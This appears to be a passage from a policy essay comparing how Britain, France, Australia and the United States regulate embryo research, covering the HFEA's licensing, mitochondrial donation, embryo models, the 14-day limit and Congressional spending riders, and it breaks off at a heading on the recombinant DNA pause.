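Another strength is that the law, unlike a rider, covers private research too. The Act's prohibitions begin with the words "No person shall", so a company that pays for its own research needs a licence just as a university does. Researchers were also used to the idea of licensing, because most had already been submitting their projects to the Voluntary Licensing Authority for five years.

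Some of these advantages would be hard to reproduce in other fields. If scientists could copy their material freely, or buy it from unregulated suppliers, inspectors would have much less to track.

### Where the system fails

The HFEA has power only over what the Act defines. The Act defines an embryo as a live human embryo, including an egg undergoing any process that could produce one. The original definition was narrower, and in 2001 a High Court judge ruled that it did not cover cloned embryos. Britain still has no specific law on structures that scientists build from stem cells to resemble embryos. The HFEA cannot decide for itself to start licensing these structures, however closely they resemble embryos. Ministers can extend the definition by regulations, but they need the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

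Critics also worry that the regulator is too close to the people it regulates. The HFEA collects fees from its licence holders, takes up to half of its ordinary members from their professions, and advises ministers on the law. It is also one of the official bodies that have recommended a limit longer than 14 days. In 2023 the HFEA consulted on reforms. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute that opposes embryo research, called it "striking" in *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* (2023) that the consultation document contained no statement on the status of the embryo. Progress Educational Trust (2023), which campaigns for embryo research, complained that in the same consultation research seemed "an afterthought for the HFEA".

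The campaigners' complaint is easier to support, because the HFEA supervises far more clinics than research projects and so spends most of its effort on patients. The charge of closeness is harder to judge. The Crick decision could count as evidence for it, since the committee approved a project that one reviewer would not support, but the committee also gave its reasons in public and attached conditions. Even a fully independent committee would reject the case against all embryo research, because Parliament decided in 1990 that some of this research is acceptable.

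Licensing decisions can also lead to lawsuits. Clinics have sued the HFEA, and Progress Educational Trust warned that such clinics might see extra inspections as persecution unless the HFEA explained how it chose whom to inspect. Outsiders can sue too. Josephine Quintavalle, a campaigner, argued that the HFEA had no power to let parents choose an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick child. The High Court agreed with her in 2002, the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2003, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, found for the HFEA in 2005. Although the case concerned treatment, it depended on how broad the powers were that Parliament had delegated. Families spent more than two years not knowing whether the treatment was lawful. Parliament later added tissue matching to the Act as a permitted reason for testing embryos.

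## Keeping a research law up to date: regulations, emergency acts and scheduled reviews

Parliament has to update the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act when scientists learn to do something it does not cover. Parliament last amended the Act itself in 2008, according to the HFEA's briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026), and has made smaller changes through regulations. It also once passed an emergency act in under three weeks. France and Australia wrote review dates into their laws. Since 2016, some British scientists have wanted to study embryos beyond 14 days, but Parliament has not yet voted on whether to allow it.

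### Adding stem cells to the list

The 1990 Act listed five purposes for embryo research, all connected with reproduction: treating infertility, and learning about congenital disease, miscarriage, contraception and genetic faults in embryos. Parliament also let ministers add purposes by regulations, but only if they concerned the development of embryos or the understanding and treatment of disease.

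In November 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin reported growing the first human embryonic stem cells. These come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. A British scientist who wanted to derive such cells to study Parkinson's disease could not apply to do so, because none of the permitted purposes covered that work. In August 2000 an expert group led by Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer, recommended that ministers add new purposes. MPs approved regulations adding them on 19 December by 366 to 174, on a free vote.

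The Lords were less comfortable with the procedure. Lord Alton, an opponent of embryo research, wanted a select committee to examine the question before the House decided it. Peers rejected his amendment by 212 to 92 in January 2001, but agreed to appoint a committee afterwards. The committee, chaired by Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, reported a year later and broadly endorsed what Parliament had done. Alton had a point, because an inquiry held after a vote can do little to inform it. Still, the whole change took just over two years from the Wisconsin announcement, and it kept the 14-day limit and the licence requirement.

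### Nineteen days in 2001

During the stem cell debates, ministers assured Parliament that the Act already covered cloned embryos. Scientists make these by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from an ordinary body cell and stimulating the egg to divide, as Scottish researchers did to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996. The Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning involves no sperm. The Pro-Life Alliance, a small anti-abortion party, went to court to argue that a cloned embryo was therefore not an embryo in law.

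On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge agreed. After the ruling, no British law prevented anyone from placing a cloned embryo in a woman, and an Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, was announcing plans to clone a baby. Ministers introduced a bill within a week, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. Its main provision, a single sentence, made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

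Parliament could move so fast because hardly anyone in either House wanted to permit cloned babies. The act did not address whether scientists could make cloned embryos for research, on which members disagreed. Anyone could make such embryos without a licence until the Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in January 2002. The House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos, reasoning that Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo outside the body. On that reading, the gap that the emergency act was meant to fill had never existed, although ministers could not have known this in November 2001. Parliament repealed the emergency act in 2008, when it put a better-worded ban in the main Act.

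### Mitochondrial donation

The 2008 amendments addressed cloning by defining which eggs, sperm and embryos a clinic may place in a woman, rather than by naming forbidden techniques. They permitted only ordinary ones, whose DNA nobody has altered. This ruled out techniques that nobody had yet invented, but also one that researchers at Newcastle University were already developing under an HFEA licence and that many members wanted to keep possible.

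Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry 37 genes, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus. A child inherits the mitochondrial genes only from its mother. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease of the brain, heart and muscles, and some women who carry such faults have lost several children. The Newcastle method, pronuclear transfer, starts with two fertilised eggs, one from the mother and one from a donor with healthy mitochondria. An embryologist discards the nuclear material from the donor's egg and replaces it with the parents' nuclear material. A second method, spindle transfer, makes the same swap before fertilisation. In both, the child gets its nuclear genes from its parents and its mitochondria almost entirely from the donor.

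In 2008, Parliament gave ministers the power to permit mitochondrial donation by regulation, rather than authorising it directly. The regulations could allow clinics to use eggs or embryos that had undergone a process "designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". Ministers could not use the power for any other purpose, such as permitting embryo editing to make a taller child.

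In 2011 the health secretary asked the HFEA to assemble a panel of experts to assess whether the techniques were safe and effective. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe and asked for specific further experiments, which gave the Newcastle team a list to work through. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that families could ethically use the treatment if it proved safe enough. The HFEA then consulted the public through workshops, a survey of nearly 1,000 people, open meetings and a questionnaire that anyone could answer, and reported general support in 2013. When the health department published draft regulations for consultation in 2014, more respondents opposed them than supported them.

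Opponents argued that the change would pass down the female line to generations who could not consent to it, and Fiona Bruce, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that nobody could reverse it. They also objected that pronuclear transfer destroys an embryo for every one it repairs, and that affected women could have a healthy child by using a donor's egg, though the child would not be genetically theirs. The Church of England, which did not object in principle, thought the safety research was unfinished. Supporters answered that the mothers understood the disease better than anyone, and that no experiment could remove all the uncertainty before the first child was born.

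There was also a dispute over whether to call the treatment genetic modification. The health department said it was not, using a working definition that covered only changes to the nucleus. Robert Winston, whose team had pioneered embryo testing, favoured the treatment but said that of course it was genetic modification, and that ministers would earn more trust by admitting it. He was surely right, and admitting it would have done ministers little harm, since both sides already knew exactly what the procedure involved.

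MPs approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 to 128, on a free vote after a 90-minute debate. The Lords approved them three weeks later, after voting 280 to 48 against a proposal from Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister, to wait for a joint committee of both Houses to examine the safety evidence and the legal position. The Commons debate was short for a decision to let doctors make inheritable changes to human DNA, but members had had seven years' notice and could draw on three scientific reviews, an ethical inquiry and two rounds of consultation, far more than they have for most bills.

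Under the regulations, the HFEA still had to approve each clinic and each patient. It waited for a fourth expert report before it accepted applications in December 2016, licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and approved the first patients in 2018. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. All eight were healthy, with faulty mitochondrial DNA either undetectable or at levels well below those that normally cause disease. In some of the children, a little of the mother's mitochondrial DNA had come across with the nucleus. The proportion could in theory rise, so doctors will have to follow the children for years.

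Seventeen years passed between the grant of the power and the published births, and Parliament took up very little of that time. It settled the moral exception early and in narrow terms, so the scientists, the regulator and the public could work through the remaining questions without the risk that a new bill would reopen all of embryo law.

### Reviews on a timetable

France schedules reviews of its bioethics laws. The first laws, passed in 1994, required Parliament to re-examine them within five years, but it did not finish the revision until 2004. The 2004 law also set a five-year deadline, and Parliament revised it in 2011. The 2011 law called for a review within seven years, which led to a new law in 2021. Every revision has been between two and five years late.

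The reviews have nonetheless changed the law substantially. The 1994 laws banned embryo research. In 2004 Parliament allowed exceptions for a trial period, and in 2011 it kept both the ban and the exceptions. The 2021 law adopted a 14-day limit and lets researchers work on embryonic stem cells without a licence after notifying the authorities. Since 2011 the national ethics committee has had to organise public debates before each revision, so legislators can see the arguments before a bill is drafted.

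France made one of the largest changes to its bioethics law between scheduled reviews. In 2013, two years after a review had kept the ban on embryo research, a new majority replaced the ban with a system of authorisation. A fixed review date guarantees that legislators will look at the law, but it does not stop them from changing it sooner or make them agree when the date arrives. The French reviews also put every bioethical question into one bill, so the 2019–21 debate was mainly a fight over fertility treatment for single women and lesbian couples, and the rules for laboratories got much less attention.

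The next round began with public debates in 2026, and Parliament's deadline is in 2028. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, October 2026) notes that the rules on embryos, stem cells and laboratory-grown models of embryos could all change.

In 2002 Australia's parliament banned cloning, both to make babies and for research, but allowed licensed research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The laws required ministers to commission an independent review after two years. A six-member committee chaired by John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, reported in December 2005. It recommended that scientists be allowed to create cloned embryos for research under licence and grow them for up to 14 days, and that the ban on cloning babies remain.

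John Howard's government did not want to act on the recommendations, but Kay Patterson, a government backbencher and former health minister, took them up in a private member's bill, and Howard allowed a free vote. The Senate passed the bill by 34 to 32 in November 2006, and the House of Representatives passed it by 82 to 62 a month later. The review clause did not oblige the government to accept any proposals, but it produced a finished set from a body that ministers did not control, which a backbencher could turn into a bill. British backbenchers have had official proposals from the HFEA since 2023 but no comparable opportunity to turn them into law.

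### Embryo models

The 2006 Australian act also adopted a new definition of an embryo that the Lockhart committee had recommended. Besides fertilised eggs, it covers anything with a human genome that has begun organised development by any other process and could reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The drafters wanted the law to cover cloned embryos, which British law had failed to do, as well as any made by later methods.

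Stem cell-based embryo models came next. Researchers take human stem cells, either from an embryo or from reprogrammed adult skin cells, and grow them in conditions that lead them to arrange themselves into something like an early embryo. They use no egg or sperm. Some models resemble the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms in its first week, and in 2023 laboratories described others that resembled embryos around the end of the second week. Nobody has shown that a model could become a fetus. When Chinese researchers put monkey models into female monkeys, a few showed early signs of pregnancy, which soon stopped.

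The models are useful partly because laboratories can make them in large numbers without patients donating embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in its briefing for the 2026 Lords debate, says they could improve understanding of miscarriage, infertility, developmental disorders and the safety of medicines in pregnancy.

In 2021 a team at Monash University in Melbourne announced one of the first models of the hollow-ball stage of an embryo, and Australia's licensing committee decided that it met the legal definition of an embryo. Scientists there now need a licence to make such models and face the same limits as if they had fertilised an egg. The council says this reading has "effectively halted" the research. British law has the opposite problem, because the Act's definition of an embryo depends on an egg. The models fall outside it, so a British laboratory can legally grow one past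 the point at which it would have to destroy an embryo.

Both definitions were reasonable responses to cloning. The British one is easier to apply, because anyone can tell whether a scientist started with an egg. The Australian one comes closer to what people care about, but a regulator has to judge what a structure could become, and the obvious test is to let it develop.

So far, British researchers have filled the gap themselves. In 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and the Progress Educational Trust (PET) published a voluntary code of practice for work on the models. The Nuffield Council supports the code for now but doubts that it will hold if a laboratory does something that horrifies people. The council wants Parliament to state that the models are not embryos, ban implanting them in a woman or an animal for reproduction, and set up a "regulatory sandbox",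 a scheme for trying out rules on a small scale. *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, an article on PET's website about the council's proposals, adds a ban on developing models that could feel pain or have awareness, should that become possible.

There is a strong case for Parliament to ban implanting the models early, without waiting for a court ruling or a scandal. Few laboratories depend on the models yet, and almost nobody wants to implant one, so the ban should be about as easy to agree on as the 2001 ban on cloning babies.

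### The 14-day limit

Ministers can add research purposes by regulations, but they cannot extend the 14-day limit on growing embryos. After researchers grew embryos to day 13 in 2016, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop on the limit, which found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from growing embryos for longer. Jonathan Montgomery, the Council's former chair, thought Parliament was unlikely to change the law without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case", according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

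In 2023 the HFEA asked the public whether Parliament should let ministers change such limits by regulations in future. Right To Life UK's *Plans to remove 14-day limit for experimenting on embryos rejected* reports that 4,429 of the 4,563 members of the public who answered, or 97 per cent, were against. This figure is a poor guide to national opinion because anyone could reply, and groups that oppose embryo research had reason to urge their supporters to do so. Subtracting these responses from the article's overall totals shows that only 91 of the 782 organisations and other interested parties who responded were opposed, but they are not a representative sample of the country either.

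Right To Life UK objects to the idea mainly on constitutional grounds, arguing that regulations get less scrutiny than a bill and let MPs avoid responsibility for an ethical choice. The mitochondrial donation regulations are a fair answer to the complaint about scrutiny, since ministers prepared them more thoroughly than they do most bills. But MPs cannot amend regulations, which is a problem for a time limit. They could sensibly vote yes or no on mitochondrial donation, but if regulations proposed a 28-day limit, an MP who would accept 21 days but not 28 could not vote for 21.

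The HFEA's board went further in November 2024 and recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days, a proposal described in PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA argued that scientists can increasingly sustain embryos past day 14 and could learn valuable things from doing so. According to the HFEA, its chief executive, Peter Thompson, acknowledged that some critics oppose all embryo research, while others accept the present law but think scientists should first learn more from the days they already have. Mary Warnock gave much the same advice as this second group in 2017.

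Some critics also dispute whether a regulator should ask for changes to the law at all. Right To Life UK cites a Commons committee that worried in 2005 that the HFEA had "crossed the boundary from regulation to advocacy". But the HFEA presumably knows better than anyone where the law causes problems, and it would be failing ministers if it didn't tell them. The objection is stronger when the HFEA's consultation papers argue for change and leave out the case against it, which Right To Life UK says happened in 2023.

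#### The citizens' summit

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began its own review in early 2025, paid for by Wellcome, a foundation that funds medical research. The council says the review had four phases, covering the science, the ethics, a public dialogue and the policy options. It worked on the dialogue with Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for consulting the public on science, and hired the polling company Ipsos and two other organisations to run it.

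The dialogue had two parts. In the first, 135 people took part in "community conversations". Some belonged to groups that medical research tends to overlook, and others had relevant personal experience. Organisers used these conversations to prepare materials for the second part, a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Ipsos chose the members from a standing panel to reflect the UK population. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes six sessions over two months, four online and two in person, totalling 25 hours. Members first learned about embryos, the law and alternatives such as embryo models, then deliberated and drew conclusions.

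The organisers also used fiction. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* (2026) presents three approaches to the limit through nine short audio scenes. In one, a Christian father and daughter disagree about embryo research. In another, a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about research into repeated miscarriage. The scenes show people how a policy might affect a life like theirs, which a briefing paper does badly. But the writer also has a good deal of influence over which considerations feel vivid, and a hoped-for treatment is easier to dramatise than an embryo's moral status.

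On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days. The extra time would let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the first stages of organ formation. The council (2026) argues that the knowledge could improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a limit for their own project, up to 30 days, and the HFEA would enforce it as a licence condition. Inspectors could still check compliance by counting days, as they do now.

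The council says its safeguards reflect what the summit's members cared about, including a clear limit in law and research that benefits the public. Right To Life UK called the proposal "macabre and deeply inhumane" and complained that the organisers never asked members to vote on scrapping the present limit, as pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026) reports. Nick Hopwood, who chaired the group overseeing the dialogue, replied that members had heard differing views and agreed principles to govern the research. His reply does not fully answer the complaint. People can agree on conditions for longer research without having chosen to allow it, so the summit is better evidence for the safeguards than for the 30-day limit.

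Anna Smajdor, the ethicist who doubts that the 14-day rule ever restrained anyone, told the Science Media Centre that the dialogue depended on promises from interested parties. She said that members of the public favoured an extension because of benefits that scientists had described to them. Scientists had once said that embryonic stem cells would cure all manner of diseases, she added, and decades later those claims look exaggerated. Senator Bartlett had complained in 1963 that Congress was in a similar position. Norah Fogarty, a stem cell scientist at King's College London, supported the report in the same collection of comments. She argued that researchers who want to understand miscarriage and congenital conditions have to study the stages at which they arise, and that the dialogue's 110 participants were a normal number for such an assembly.

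Both can be right. Fogarty shows that the answers probably lie in the third and fourth weeks, and Smajdor shows that nobody knows how many treatments will follow. A legislator could accept an extension for the first reason alone, but should then defend it as a chance to learn more, not as a cure for miscarriage.

#### What ministers have said

The government has not taken up the idea. In July 2025, when asked about the HFEA's recommendation, the health minister Baroness Merron said her department had "no current plans" to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

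Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, opened the Lords debate on fertility law on 4 June 2026 by asking for a select committee and a draft bill. She suggested that even a small reform could let ministers extend the 14-day limit on embryo research by regulations. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her three children after IVF, opposed going past 14 days. She accepted that the research might lead to treatments, but thought that becoming a distinct individual matters to an embryo's moral status. Winston thought that the HFEA had been important in its time but was no longer fit for purpose.

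The minister, Baroness Blake, said that the programme for the session was full, so the government could not reform the Act in it. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a transcript of the debate, also records similar answers that ministers had given to Baroness Owen, a Conservative, when she asked about online fertility companies, which the HFEA cannot regulate. In June 2025 they told her they would decide what to do "at the earliest opportunity", and in January 2026 they said they would decide how they "might move forward".

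Other reforms have priority over embryo research. In its briefing for the debate, the HFEA asked for reform in three areas, all concerning fertility clinics and their patients, and did not mention the 14-day limit. If ministers find time for a bill, they will have a reason to leave the limit out, because changing it would attract most of the opposition and help the fewest voters.

Deech warned peers that revising the Act takes years. In January 2004 the government announced the review that led to the 2008 amendments, and the new rules for research took effect in October 2009. If ministers started in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, a new limit would come into force in late 2032, sixteen years after scientists first had to destroy embryos because of the current limit.

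## Control through public money: spending bans in the United States

Since 1996, Congress has refused to pay for research that harms human embryos, through a paragraph it attaches to a spending law each year. But no federal law requires a licence for embryo research or sets a limit, like Britain's 14 days, on how long scientists may keep an embryo alive. In another paragraph from 1996, Congress told government health officials not to promote gun control, and federal research on gun injuries almost stopped within a few years.

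### How a rider works

Federal programmes generally need one law that creates them and sets their rules, and another each year that provides their money. In the mid-1800s, both chambers of Congress adopted formal rules against making policy in spending bills, because policy disputes kept delaying the money. Saturno (2023), in *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, explains that the rules still allow a "limitation", which only withholds money. Because Congress need not fund an activity it has authorised, it may also specify what its money must not be spent on.

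Drafters phrase a rider as a prohibition, usually beginning "None of the funds". When the House debated money for fortifications for 1910, the chair rejected an amendment requiring all material to be American-made, but allowed a reworded version that barred spending on anything except American goods. A proper limitation also cannot give officials new duties. A member can use one to stop the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from paying for a kind of experiment, but not to make NIH license the experiment or inspect the laboratory.

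Members can get around the rules. The chair enforces them only when someone objects, and the House typically votes in advance to bar such objections. If a provision that breaks the rules becomes law, it has the same force as any other law (Congressional Research Service 2007).

A rider often starts in the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills. Members vote on the whole package, and the president must sign or veto all of it. Lawyers at each agency then decide what the rider covers, and the agency writes the restriction into the conditions of its grants. A committee can renew the rider by copying it into the next bill. If Congress cannot agree on a new bill, it may fund the government for the rest of the year through a stopgap law, which generally keeps the old conditions and funding levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services,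 and Education*.

Spending bans require very little technical knowledge. The sponsor names an activity and forbids spending on it, without having to estimate a risk or design an inspection, and the agency's existing grant staff enforce the ban. The process doesn't require anyone to ask a scientist whether the ban's wording fits the research.

### The embryo rider

In 1994 NIH asked a panel that included ethicists, policy analysts and patients' advocates which embryo research the government should fund. In September the panel recommended funding research on embryos left over from IVF, if the donors consented, and in some cases the creation of embryos for research. President Clinton immediately rejected funding the creation of embryos. The panel also approved deriving stem cells from leftover embryos, four years before anyone had done it. A D.C. Circuit judge called the panellists "foresighted"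 in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012).

Republicans won both chambers of Congress six weeks after the panel reported. Two House Republicans, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, then wrote a rider that went much further than Clinton had. According to Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, the House Appropriations Committee approved it in 1995 and the full House never voted on it separately. The bill containing it reached the floor on 25 January 1996, soon after two government shutdowns, and a member who objected to the embryo rider would have had to vote against keeping the government open. The House passed the bill that evening after an hour of debate. The Senate passed it the next day by 82 to 8, and Clinton signed it.

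The rider bars federal health money for creating embryos for research, and for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed" or knowingly put at more than a small risk. It defines an embryo as any organism derived by fertilisation, cloning or any other means from human eggs or sperm, and Congress later added ordinary body cells as a source. This definition plainly covers cloned embryos, whereas the House of Lords had to decide whether the British one did. Congress had a binding rule sixteen months after the panel's report. Parliament took more than six years after Warnock's, but it also had to set up a regulator and decide what research to permit, which Congress did not do.

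### Making stem cells and using them

James Thomson's Wisconsin team used private money to derive the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Deriving the cells destroys the embryo, but the cells multiply in the laboratory, so researchers can use one line for years without destroying another embryo. Congress had written the rider with IVF research in mind, and NIH now needed to know whether it could fund scientists to use cells that somebody else had derived.

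In January 1999, Harriet Rabb, the chief lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, decided that NIH could fund research on human pluripotent stem cells. Rabb (1999), in *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, noted that the rider protects only an "organism", and that the cells cannot carry out all the functions of life or grow into a person. She cited a scientific dictionary and a Senate hearing where the witnesses, including a spokesman for the Catholic bishops, had agreed that the cells are not organisms.

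Dickey and dozens of other Members of Congress (1999) protested that the phrase "research in which" embryos are destroyed covers any project that depends on destroying one. They said Congress would have named only the act of destruction if that was all it meant, just as the clause on creating embryos names only the act of creation. They also compared the rider with the law on fetal tissue, which bars funding for transplant research if anyone changed the timing or method of an abortion to obtain the tissue. HHS (1999) replied that the rider applies to projects that destroy embryos, "and not to research preceding or following such research projects".

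Rabb was right that stem cells are not embryos, but this did not answer the members' main complaint, about paying for work that required destroying an embryo. HHS's reply did answer it, and the ban's wording supports both readings. Nobody had thought much about that wording in 1995, because no embryo research then separated destroying the embryo from the later work in this way.

NIH withheld funding for the research until August 2000, when it published guidelines after receiving about 50,000 comments (NIH 2000). In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited funding to existing cell lines, then thought to number about 60. He vetoed both bills that Congress passed to widen this policy. President Obama removed Bush's limit in 2009. In early 2026, NIH paused new submissions to its registry of approved lines (Seger 2026, *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest*). Congress kept the rider throughout,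 but presidents and their officials decided what it meant for stem cell research.

### *Sherley v. Sebelius*

In August 2009 James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who studied adult stem cells, sued to stop NIH from funding research on embryonic ones. A district judge, Royce Lamberth, dismissed the case on the grounds that they had no right to sue. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in June 2010 that they could sue because they competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for grants. On 23 August Lamberth found that the rider clearly barred the funding and ordered NIH to stop it. The appeals court suspended his order within weeks and overturned it in April 2011. That July Lamberth reluctantly ruled for NIH. Stanford Law School's *Good News for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2011) welcomed the decision as a step towards ending uncertainty that he had largely created.

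The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld this ruling in August 2012. It had already decided that "research" could mean either a long process that begins with destroying the embryo or a single project that uses the cells. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so NIH won. The plaintiffs also argued that federal grants increase demand for new cell lines and so put future embryos at risk. The court answered that Congress had not banned research that merely gives someone an incentive to harm embryos.

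The three judges did not agree on the reasoning. Karen Henderson thought the rider plainly forbade the funding, and that the court owed NIH no deference because Congress had not put any one agency in charge of the rider. Janice Rogers Brown also rejected deference, but she gave weight to the fact that Congress had renewed the wording after Clinton announced that he would fund the research, and in every year of Bush's presidency. A 2001 House report had also said the rider should not block research that followed Bush's policy. Brown still thought an "increasingly Delphic, decade-old single paragraph rider" was hardly adequate to settle such a question.

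The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2013. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, although it left earlier decisions in place. Judges will therefore have more say over what future riders mean, and agency lawyers will have less.

### The gun-injury rider

Dickey also sponsored the 1996 rider on guns. By the early 1990s, public health researchers had found that a gun in the home increases the risk of homicide. According to WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding*, the National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, accused them of bias and lobbied against the gun research budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Dickey's rider forbade the CDC to use its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut $2.6 million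 from the CDC's budget, the exact amount the agency had been spending on gun research, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Omnibus Federal Spending Bill Explicitly OKs Gun Research* (2018).

The rider's wording did not forbid research. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre, told PolitiFact (*Spending bill's gun research line*) that the agency had never lobbied, but that the rider was "a warning". He also called it a compromise that gave nervous legislators political cover to keep funding other injury research. The CDC went on funding some gun studies for a while. Rosenberg lost his job in 1999, and the money then dried up.

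Congress had not said what counted as promoting gun control. If a study found that a gun law saved lives, officials could not be sure whether publishing it would break the rider, and a wrong guess could put the whole injury centre's budget at risk. Daniel Webster, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in MPR News' *Proposed budget allows CDC to study gun violence, researchers skeptical* (2018) that the CDC would study uncontroversial measures, such as mediating gang disputes, but had avoided others.

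Publications on gun violence fell by 64 per cent between 1998 and 2012, and the number of researchers in the field also fell, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study cited by Congressional Digest. By 2017 gun violence killed about as many Americans as sepsis but received less than 1 per cent as much research funding, according to KFF Health News' *Congress to fund gun violence research for the first time since 1990s*. The fall in publications does not show how much damage the rider's wording did, because the field also lost its funding and falling murder rates in the 1990s may have reduced interest.

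The lost money probably did more harm than the rider's wording, though the 1996 cut also showed officials how cautiously they should read that wording. In 2013 Obama ordered the CDC to study gun violence, but Congress gave it no money to do so. One study followed, of Wilmington, Delaware, and critics thought it broke little new ground. In March 2018, a month after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress stated that the CDC could study the subject. Four months later there was still no money, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun violence research funding blocked*. In December 2019 Congress approved $25 million, half for the CDC and half for NIH, as Good Morning America's *Congress approves unprecedented $25 million gun violence research* reports. Congress kept the rider, but federally funded research resumed anyway.

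Vagueness had the opposite effect on stem cell research. NIH's leaders wanted to fund it and had the president's support, so their lawyers interpreted the embryo rider as allowing it. The reach of a vague rider depends heavily on what the officials applying it want and what they fear Congress will do next.

### Work that public money does not reach

Thomson did not need permission from a national regulator to derive his cells, though a privately funded scientist in Britain would have. An American company can still create embryos for research, or keep them past 14 days, unless its state forbids it. States can also fund research that Congress will not, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

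Harold Varmus, NIH's director, argued in an NIH statement that federal funding would bring more openness and oversight to stem cell research. He had a reason to make this argument because he wanted to fund the work, but it holds for any research that private backers will support. When the government refuses to pay for an experiment, it gives up its easiest means of supervising the work. Limits on federal money for pathogen research likewise leave privately funded experiments without that supervision.

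Congress can restrict private research through a rider if the researchers need a federal agency's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear trials of new treatments, and since December 2015 a rider has barred it from considering any that use an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. No company can lawfully start such a trial, whoever pays for it. The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, which Britain allows under licence. Nita Lowey, a Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, disliked this "blanket denial" without regard to "the merit of the individual case", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Private laboratory work on embryos that nobody intends to implant needs no FDA approval, so the rider does not affect it.

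### The case for refusing to pay

Wicker, by then a senator, told a hearing in 2010 that if embryonic stem cell research happened at all, it "should be paid for with nontaxpayer funds". This position is much milder than Enoch Powell's because it lets scientists who see nothing wrong in the work carry on, while people who think it kills human beings do not have to pay for it. Critics can reply that taxpayers already fund many things they consider wrong, such as wars, and that patients who hope for a cure pay taxes too. That is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to opt out, but it does not show that a majority in Congress must fund research it objects to.

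Defenders also say that yearly renewal, unlike a permanent law, makes legislators reconsider a ban. This has sometimes happened. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, the Democrat in charge of the FDA's spending bill, left the embryo-editing rider out of his draft. Robert Aderholt, a Republican, proposed putting it back, and the committee agreed by voice vote (Wagner, *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*). Lowey accepted the amendment, although she thought such questions belonged to the committees that write policy. Congress had first adopted the rider without debate, so the annual renewal at least gave members a chance to reconsider it.

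The older riders are weaker evidence for this defence. Congress has renewed the embryo rider for thirty years with hardly any change to its wording, even after Brown's criticism. Dickey came to regret what had happened to gun research, and in 2012 he and Rosenberg wrote an article calling for more of it, but Congress took seven more years to provide the money.

Annual renewal also puts permitted research at risk. Republicans sought a rider to the 2026 budget that would have eliminated gun violence prevention research, according to *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider*, a statement from the office of Democratic congressman Bobby Scott. Negotiators dropped it. President Trump had also asked Congress to abolish the CDC's injury centre, and CT Mirror (2026) reports that Congress rebuffed his health cuts. Neither decision binds the next Congress, so researchers who depend on the money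 have to make the case for it again every year.

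## The recombinant DNA pause and the laws Congress did not pass

In July 1974 a small group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. In 1976 NIH issued safety rules for the research and made them a condition of its grants. During 1977 and 1978 members of Congress tried and failed to extend those rules to private companies by law. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the research.

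### Scientists stop themselves

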